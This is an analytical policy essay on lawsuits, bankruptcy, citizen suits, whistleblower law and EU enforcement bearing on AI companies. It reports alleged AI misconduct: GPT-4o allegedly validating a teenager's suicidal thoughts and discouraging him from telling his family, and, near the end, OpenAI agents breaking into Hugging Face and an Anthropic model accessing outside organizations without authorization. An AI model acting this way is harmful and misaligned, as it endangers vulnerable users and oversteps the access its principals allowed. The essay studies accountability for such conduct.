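Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the complaint, as summarized in Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), call it the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the GPT-4o model made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

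The Raines claim strict liability and negligence, for both the design and the lack of warnings, and wrongful death. They also claim a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which California later used against OpenAI too. According to Anderson Kill, the theory is that OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen the outcome from the way it designed and trained the model. Besides damages, the parents want a court order requiring age checks and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

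OpenAI denies responsibility. It answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that he broke OpenAI's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The last point may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, because a plaintiff can reply that a company should expect a desperate teenager to get around safeguards.

MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) covers seven complaints filed on one day in November 2025, which accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' breakdown of the first eight cases. Five concerned deaths, and three of the people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, whom laws that protect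 only children would not have covered.

In February 2026, a judge combined 12 cases from several California counties before one court in San Francisco. By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Each case keeps its own plaintiffs and facts, but a single judge can manage the exchange of evidence and decide the common legal questions. OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service.

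A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Besides the injury cases, OpenAI faces a proposed federal class action over its collection of children's data, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### Why these suits depend less on who holds office

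No official has to approve a private injury suit, and none can drop it. The families' lawyers usually work for a share of the recovery, so a family needs little money to start. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose father is among the San Francisco plaintiffs, lived in Lebanon. No American attorney general answers to his family, but the case could begin without one taking an interest in his death. Axios quotes Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, comparing law firms like his to "private attorneys general" at a time of gridlock in Washington.

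Plaintiffs can also use discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that even a defendant with a good legal defense may first have to hand over records of its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. Discovery can show, for example, whether OpenAI's staff warned against releasing GPT-4o.

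Discovery also burdens families. OpenAI reportedly asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial. Judges often let companies mark documents confidential, so the plaintiffs' lawyers may learn a great deal that the public won't see unless the case goes to trial.

Politics still matters indirectly. Congress or a state legislature can grant companies immunity or change what plaintiffs must prove, and politicians or voters choose the judges. But passing a law takes far more effort than canceling the FTC's order against Rytr, which took two votes.

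### Where injury suits fail

Causation may be the hardest part of these cases. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and others may be alive because it urged them to call a helpline. A jury has to decide what would have happened to one particular person if the chatbot had been designed more safely. Chat logs help because they record what the chatbot wrote in the user's last hours, evidence that the parents who sued over the Osbourne song didn't have.

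When the user harms someone else, the user's crime is another step between the chatbot and the injury. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is weaker when staff had a specific reason for concern. In suits over another shooting, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI did nothing when the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations.

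Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which shields a social network from most claims over users' posts. A chatbot generates its own sentences, so the company seems at least partly responsible for creating them, and two of the law's authors have said it was never meant to cover chatbot output. Character.AI could have made a stronger Section 230 argument than OpenAI, because its users write the characters' descriptions, but it didn't rely on the law when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case. Whether Section 230 covers chatbots remains unsettled, and an appeals court ruling for the companies could end many suits before discovery.

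Companies also put arbitration clauses in their terms of service to send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a jury. In September 2025, a Texas mother told a Senate hearing that Character.AI had tried to hold her son to terms he accepted at 15, including a $100 limit on liability. A minor can often cancel a contract, and parents suing over their own loss can argue that they never agreed to the terms. Adult users have a weaker case for avoiding arbitration. Courts don't enforce every clause, though. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, although that case was about competition, not injury.

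A family that accepts a confidential settlement is paid sooner and avoids a painful trial, and it has no duty to others to refuse. But the public doesn't get to see the evidence, and other families have no verdict to cite. Florida law voids contract terms that conceal a "public hazard." This might limit secrecy in cases like Garcia's, though its application to chatbots appears untested.

Injury suits are also slow. The judge who granted coordination of the cases in San Francisco also paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that month. A jury may eventually compensate the Raines, but any order about the model's design will come long after OpenAI replaced it.

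Some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to sue over. If a chatbot makes a million pupils slightly worse at concentrating, no pupil has a claim worth a lawyer's time, and an institution that sues on their behalf may lose. A California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google and other social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

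### Selling Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). So the lawsuits may have contributed to the failure, but the company was also spending more than it earned.

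The company's bankruptcy filing automatically paused private lawsuits against it. Governments can continue cases that protect public safety, but they can't collect money judgments outside the bankruptcy. Injured families generally have no collateral, so they can be paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.

The company is selling its assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which allows a sale outside the normal course of business if the judge approves. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes the assets as "free and clear" of all claims to the fullest extent the section authorizes. This generally means that a buyer can acquire the app without the old injury claims, and that people with those claims share whatever money the old company receives. The buyer must still obey the law when operating the app.

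Under Section 363, a company that promised users not to transfer their personal data can sell it only in a way consistent with that promise, or after the judge has considered the privacy risks and found no showing that the sale would break other laws. In the second case, the law calls for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the judge.

In November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale of Character.AI, which held the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before the company selected it. It offered $10 million in cash under a contract that didn't require it to keep existing privacy protections. The attorneys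 general argued that state law barred the sale of chats that were sensitive or that users had written as minors, and that the platform couldn't change hands without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require.

The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose the name, Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Character.ai announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company owns. The judge has not yet approved either sale. A hearing is set for December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expects to complete both sales around December 31.

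The announced terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. The attorneys general had asked for at least that much, and their pressure probably contributed, though the company hasn't explained the change. The exclusion may not cover children who gave a false age, or adults whose accounts contain chats from when they were under 18.

A family that sues Character.ai now may win a large judgment and collect only a fraction of it. The cash part of the winning bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Adding all of Disney's payment brings the total to $44.7 million, which is less than the company's debts at filing, even before subtracting the costs of the bankruptcy. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in the 2024 deal for the company's technology and founders, but much of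 that went to investors. Families can still try to recover from a solvent co-defendant such as Google, as Garcia did, but only if they can prove its own part in the harm. Requiring chatbot makers to carry insurance for large judgments would address the problem more directly.

The attorneys general could appear in the bankruptcy on behalf of millions of users who had no lawyer and, in most cases, no injury large enough to sue over. Private suits had exposed the danger to children, but the attorneys general were better placed to contest the transfer of all users' data.

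### A right to sue for a fixed sum

A legislature can make smaller claims worth bringing by granting a private right of action with fixed damages for each violation, which plaintiffs can recover even if they can't prove a financial loss. California did this for companion chatbots with SB 243, in force since January 2026. The law requires operators to maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. An injured user can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees.

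Such a law reduces several of the obstacles. A plaintiff can use the company's records to prove that a reminder was missing, without debating whether a chatbot is a product, and the fees make a modest case worth a lawyer's time. The plaintiff still has to show that the violation caused an injury, but no longer has to put a dollar amount on it.

Critics object that fixed damages encourage lawyers to search for technical mistakes and multiply the damages by the number of users. If a software error hid the reminder from 500,000 minors and each could show an injury, one violation per minor would cost the company $500 million at $1,000 per violation. A company facing that risk may settle even a weak case.

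Laws on fingerprints and face scans provide evidence both for and against letting individuals sue. Illinois has let individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation since 2008. Texas adopted a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, and none sued under it until 2022. By then, Illinois users had won a $650 million settlement from Facebook. But in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the law anew with each scan, which exposed the restaurant chain White Castle, by its own estimate, to more than $17 billion in damages for scanning its employees' fingerprints. The next year, legislators limited each person to one recovery. Texas enforced its law late but obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024, more than twice the Illinois settlement.

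Another objection is that juries make uneven rules. A jury in San Francisco may find a design defective that a jury in Dallas accepts, even though the developer sells the same model in both cities. Appeals courts can reduce the inconsistency, but only after years. The objection is stronger when juries decide whether a model is safe enough than when they decide whether an operator displayed a required notice. Fixed damages therefore suit narrow duties that anyone can check, preferably with a limit per person and a chance to correct honest mistakes. For deaths and serious injuries, negligence and product liability remain more useful because a jury can base the award on the loss.

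Fixed damages would not remove the standing requirement in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs a concrete harm even when Congress has set the damages. State courts can apply looser rules, but the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois leave penalties to the attorney general.

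## Citizen suits and rewards for whistleblowers

Since 1970, the Clean Air Act has let private groups sue polluters even if regulators see nothing wrong, so penalties don't depend only on public officials. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI, which develops the Grok models, under the Act over the gas turbines that power one of its data centers. The case tests whether private enforcers can keep going when the federal government wants them to stop, though it isn't about Grok's safety. Enforcement depends more on employees when neighbors can't see a violation, and several laws and bills protect or pay employees who report violations.

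### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI ran trailer-mounted gas turbines without air permits at its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The county health department initially treated them as temporary equipment. In June 2025 the NAACP gave notice that it would sue, and about two weeks later the county granted a permit for 15 turbines. xAI had applied months earlier, so the threat of a lawsuit may not have caused the decision.

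xAI built a power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the NAACP alleges that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed turbines there without permits between August and December 2025, and that there were at least 27 by April. The NAACP estimates that the plant could release roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

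Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permits. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in a rule on turbine emissions that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary. But neither the EPA nor the state required xAI to get a permit.

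### How a Clean Air Act citizen suit works

The act lets private parties sue a company that violates an emission standard or a permit requirement. Before suing over an emission standard, they have to notify the company, the state and the EPA, and wait 60 days. During that time, the company can comply or regulators can bring their own case. If the EPA or the state sues and pursues the case diligently, private parties can't bring a separate one.

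The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14. Its lawyers say xAI added turbines after receiving the notice, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). A waiting period therefore has a drawback if the company uses it to expand.

A court can order the company to comply, fine it, or both. The NAACP (2026) asked for an order shutting the plant until xAI gets permits and installs pollution controls, and for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year could cost xAI up to $45.4 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53. If a judge counted each of 27 turbines as a separate violation, the yearly maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Any fine goes to the US Treasury. The NAACP can recover its legal costs but can't profit from the fine,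 which makes it harder to accuse the group of suing for money.

A friendly government can use the bar on duplicate suits to protect a company. An agency can file its own case and settle for a small fine, leaving the private group with nothing to pursue. Judges can ask whether the agency was diligent, but they usually defer to the agency. In the xAI dispute, the federal government tried to protect the company more directly.

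### The government's attempt to end the case

On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the NAACP's suit as a plaintiff and then dismiss the suit. It was the first time the United States had done this in a citizen suit against a private defendant, according to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*.

*The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (Department of Justice, 2026) argues that the Clean Air Act, which lets the government join any citizen suit, must also let it end one, because the government has the main responsibility for enforcement. It also argues that the Constitution gives the president, not a private group, the power to seek penalties on behalf of the United States. The department's practical argument was national security. A Pentagon official declared that Grok was one of only three models suitable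 for critical operations on the Pentagon's classified networks, and that it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. But the department also told the judge that she had no authority to examine its reasons, citing *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Supreme Court's 1985 decision on refusals to enforce.

The government seemed unsure who was asking the court to dismiss the air pollution lawsuit against xAI. The EPA said it wasn't a party when ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* reported on the motion. In July, the Justice Department had to add the EPA administrator's support, which *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) calls the correction of an apparent mistake.

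The statutory argument is weak. Congress required officials to bring and diligently pursue their own case before blocking a citizen suit, which would be pointless if they could veto any suit. Greenberg Traurig also distinguishes a decision not to punish a known violation, which is ordinary enforcement discretion, from a decision that no permit was needed, which is a reading of the law that courts normally check.

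Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on October 19 but refused to dismiss it. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the act that would let the government dismiss the case on its own, as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Four days later the government asked her to declare that the suit couldn't continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

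On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines aren't mobile sources under Mississippi's rules and that the state regulator's contrary view didn't bind the court. She disagreed with the company's claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional, reasoning that the plaintiffs aren't using the president's power because they "sue on their own behalf, in their own name" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

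The case continues, and no court has decided whether xAI broke the law. In late October, eight months after the notice, the plant was still running. The federal appeals court for the region could also take a different view. Several of its judges questioned private enforcement of federal law when dissenting in a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*. *Trump v. Slaughter* may help the government there, because the Supreme Court treated seeking penalties as part of the executive power. If the government's theory succeeds, it would likely reach antitrust and civil rights laws as well, according to E&E News' *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases*.

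### What an AI safety law would need

Congress or a state could also allow citizen suits under an AI safety law, but copying the Clean Air Act's wording wouldn't be enough. The NAACP's lawyers could rely on drone footage showing turbines running, whereas outsiders can't see that a developer skipped a safety test. Citizen suits would work best for duties the public can check, such as publishing a safety framework or an auditor's report. They would work badly for incident reports, which California and New York exempt from their public records laws.

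Standing is the harder problem, because a plaintiff in federal court needs both permission from Congress to sue and an injury. Judge Brown confirmed that the Clean Air Act gave the NAACP this permission, which *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) calls statutory standing. To show an injury, the NAACP relies on members allegedly harmed by the pollution. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted that people who avoided a river because of pollution were injured, and that fines paid to the government could help them by deterring further pollution.

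Suing over a dangerous model is difficult because courts usually treat a risk that everyone shares as a political matter. If a developer skips a test for biological weapons, for example, everyone faces slightly more risk. Congress could partly get around this by giving people a legal right to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over being denied campaign finance information that they said the law entitled them to. With such a right, a hospital that uses a model could argue that it needed a missing safety report to protect its patients. Since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), though, it would probably have to show that not having the report had some real effect on it.

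States can set looser standing rules for their own courts, but loose rules can be abused, as they were in California. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. Some lawyers sent threats to large numbers of small businesses over trivial violations and asked for quick settlements. Voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property. Such abuse is less of a risk under an AI law, because there are few frontier developers and they can afford lawyers. A legislature could also require notice, give the company time to fix minor violations, and send the penalties to the state, as the Clean Air Act sends them to the Treasury.

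Finally, the law should specify what the government may do after joining a case. The Clean Air Act doesn't explicitly bar officials from dismissing a citizen suit, and the parties spent more than four months arguing over whether they could. A sentence in the statute would make Congress's intention clear, but it couldn't settle the constitutional question.

### Protection from retaliation

Employees can often see problems that outsiders can't, but they risk their jobs by reporting them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls a general California labor law the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies. The law bars employers from punishing workers who report a violation of law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

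SB 53 fills part of that gap by protecting employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a person in the company with power to act if they reasonably believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Engineers outside safety work get less protection, even if they find the problem.

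Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect all current and former employees and independent contractors who report federal violations or substantial and specific dangers to public safety or national security. A worker punished for reporting could get their job back and twice their lost pay. Companies couldn't use contracts to waive these rights. This matters because OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign broad nondisparagement agreements or lose vested equity, a practice it dropped in 2024 after it became public.

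In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) support the bill and argue that it places very little burden on companies, since they only have to refrain from retaliating. They note that it wouldn't protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, and probably wouldn't protect disclosures of fears about highly speculative harms. Those limits protect trade secrets, since a right to disclose anything about a model could let an employee take its technical secrets to a competitor.

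Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also want Congress to pass the bill but find several gaps. The bill wouldn't protect someone for reporting a violation of SB 53 by itself, because that is a state law. It would protect reports of a danger only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond," so an employer could point to any response, however superficial. It also leaves out people who test a developer's models while working for someone else. Narrow definitions have excluded whistleblowers before. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under a 2002 law on corporate fraud, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

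### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

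The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't show who is right. Even if the researchers' account is accurate, whistleblower law may not help them much. METR isn't a government agency or a manager at OpenAI, so telling it about a danger isn't a protected report under SB 53 and wouldn't be one under the federal bill. Gitau and colleagues propose extending coverage to outside evaluators, which would protect METR's staff when they report a problem but wouldn't protect people who report one to METR.

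The researchers would have a better claim if they had also raised a serious danger or a violation with their managers or the attorney general. Under SB 53, they would then have to show that this report contributed to the firing. OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for a legitimate reason. The company's investigation and its treatment of other employees who broke the same policies would be central to that defense. If it had only warned those employees, its explanation would look much weaker.

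A company can lawfully fire a safety researcher who mishandles secrets, and some such firings will be justified. But safety staff often need to share sensitive information with outside evaluators, so a vague confidentiality policy makes it easy for an employer to find a reason to fire someone inconvenient. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both sides, as would a law that treated approved evaluators as protected recipients.

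### Rewards from an agency

Protection from retaliation at best restores an employee's earlier position, often after years of litigation, while a reward gives them a reason to take the risk of reporting. The SEC's whistleblower program, which Congress created in 2010, pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold. An AI developer's employee could use the program if the company misled investors about safety, but not merely because it skipped a test.

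The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would extend whistleblower rewards to export controls. The Commerce Department would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collected from violators, such as companies that smuggled advanced AI chips. Export fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. An illegal $50 million shipment could therefore bring a $100 million fine and a reward of $10 million to $30 million.

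The same percentages would achieve little under SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million. The reward would be at most $300,000, and the state might never bring a case. If the agency has a 0.4 chance of acting and a 0.8 chance of winning when it does, and the whistleblower's share is 20 percent, the expected reward from a $1 million fine is $64,000. A senior researcher with company shares could lose far more than that by leaving. With a $90 million fine, the expected reward is $5.76 million.

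Politics can still influence whether the agency acts. A whistleblower can give the SEC perfect evidence and get nothing if the commissioners decline to sue. A court can review a refusal to pay an award after a successful case, but it will rarely review a decision not to bring one. The Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, would have the same control over chip cases. An official could protect a company by not bringing a case, without issuing an order or giving a public explanation.

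Even so, a tip can be useful after the first official ignores it. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so the next administration may still be able to use the evidence, even if the company has friends in the current one.

### Qui tam and the power to dismiss

Qui tam lets an insider go to court without waiting for an agency. Under the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against cheating the government, a private person files a complaint in secret and gives the Justice Department the evidence. The department has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over, and often gets extensions. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A successful whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. The defendant can owe three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each false claim.

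For AI companies, the law matters mainly when they sell to the government. Suppose a developer falsely certifies that a model passed required security tests and is paid $40 million for it. If a court treats the whole payment as the loss, the company owes triple that amount, $120 million. A whistleblower who won the case without the government joining would get $30 million to $36 million of it. A developer that skipped a test but sold nothing to the government would owe nothing under this law.

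| Design | What the insider can get | How an official can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | The job back or compensation | Ignore the report, though the employee can still sue over the firing |
| Agency reward | 10 to 30 percent of penalties in the SEC program | Bring no case |
| Qui tam | Usually 15 to 30 percent of the recovery | Ask a judge to dismiss the case |

The Justice Department can end a qui tam case even after it has declined to take over. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a doctor accused a company of helping hospitals overbill Medicare. The government stayed out for years, then decided that the burden of producing documents outweighed the likely recovery and asked for dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the government can seek dismissal if it first joins the case, and that judges should give the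 whistleblower a hearing but nearly always grant the request.

The Justice Department relied on *Polansky* in the xAI case too, but the False Claims Act expressly allows the government to dismiss a case over the whistleblower's objection, and the Clean Air Act has no such provision. If an AI safety law included qui tam on the usual terms, an administration could end a case against a favored developer much more easily than it could end the NAACP's suit. It would at least have to do so openly, by filing a motion. Congress could make dismissal harder by requiring written reasons and letting the judge reject a dismissal that served no public purpose, though a court might find that this limits the president too much.

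Qui tam itself is being challenged as unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, accused her employer and others of exaggerating patients' illnesses to get higher Medicare payments, and the government left her to pursue the case alone. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Mizelle dismissed it, holding that Zafirov was exercising the power of a federal officer without having been appointed as the Constitution requires. Zafirov and the government appealed, and the federal appeals court in Atlanta heard arguments in December 2025. Other appeals courts had upheld qui tam. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question, although three justices signaled in *Polansky* that it deserved consideration.

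Judge Brown defended citizen suits on the ground that the NAACP sues in its own name over harm to itself. A qui tam plaintiff sues for the United States, so qui tam is more exposed to this attack. But qui tam has the advantage on standing. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that whistleblowers can rely on the government's injury, because Congress has in effect assigned them part of the government's claim. So qui tam would let an employee sue over a skipped safety test that hadn't injured anyone, but a court might hold that Congress can't give a private person that power.

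A state can avoid most of this problem, because the federal rules on appointing officers don't apply to people enforcing state law. California already lets employees sue for penalties owed to the state when an employer violates the state's labor code, and gives workers a share. A similar clause in SB 53 would let an insider bring a case that the attorney general had ignored. The legislature would still have to decide whether the attorney general could dismiss such a case.

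### Objections to bounties

The most common objection is that rewards attract false or opportunistic claims. An employee facing dismissal for poor work might claim to have found a safety violation, and a company can lose a large contract because of even a baseless accusation. The SEC model partly addresses this because it pays only after a successful case, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. Qui tam is riskier because a whistleblower can continue a weak case after the government declines it. A judge can make the whistleblower pay the defendant's legal fees if the suit was clearly frivolous, but that doesn't reverse harm such as a lost contract.

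Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where qui tam is often available because the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent in other industries. They found no sign that the stronger incentive led to more frivolous suits. The result may not fully apply to AI, because health care differs from other industries in more than the availability of qui tam, and billing fraud is easier to define than carelessness with an AI model.

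A bounty may also tempt an employee to wait while a violation grows, because a bigger penalty means a bigger reward. For AI, that would defeat the purpose of stopping a dangerous practice early. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an employee who waits may lose the reward to a colleague who reports first. Companies also worry that staff will go to the government before telling anyone who could fix the problem. To address this, if an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the date of the internal report as the date it was told.

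Complaints about frontier AI raise more serious security concerns than complaints about accounting. A complaint about a model's ability to help build a weapon might contain instructions that an attacker could use. Federal law already protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But an agency that pays for evidence also needs a secure way to receive it and staff who can understand it.

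The hardest objection to answer is that bounties encourage people to pursue the cases with the largest recoveries. A lawyer who works for a share of the recovery will prefer a $100 million billing fraud to a missing biological risk assessment with a $1 million maximum fine, even if the missing assessment is far more dangerous. Legislators could set a minimum reward for serious safety violations, but somebody would have to fund it when the fine was small. They could also raise the fines, but companies would resist that much harder than a rule against firing whistleblowers.

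## The European Union: the Commission and the independent national authorities

The European Union has two main laws that bind AI developers, enforced by different bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It has had that power only since August 2026 and doesn't appear to have used it to fine anyone. National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and no government may instruct them. They have had their powers since 2018, but in March 2026 a court annulled the only fine any of them had issued over the launch of ChatGPT.

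### The AI Office's powers

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document how the models work and to have a copyright policy. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, its developer also has to assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. For the first year, nobody could fine a company for neglecting these duties.

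The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026, and works through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and require a company to correct a violation. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a €600 million fine, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

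The Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That may be enough to question a handful of frontier developers, but probably not to test each of their new models.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received one. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative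 until then. The requests suggested that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Two of them, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, concerned OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model accessing three outside organizations without authorization, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. A formal request is stronger than an informal one because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer.

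It's unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The act mostly binds a company once it has put a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models in a test. The Commission could answer that a developer has to manage risks throughout a model's life, and that these models were closely related to ones already on sale. If that argument fails, the Commission will have the same problem as California's emergency office, which found that the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

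Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, was more confident, saying on September 11 that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, the Commission had announced no recall, fine or finding of a violation under the act. Four months is too short a period to call this weak enforcement, since EU competition cases against technology companies usually take years.

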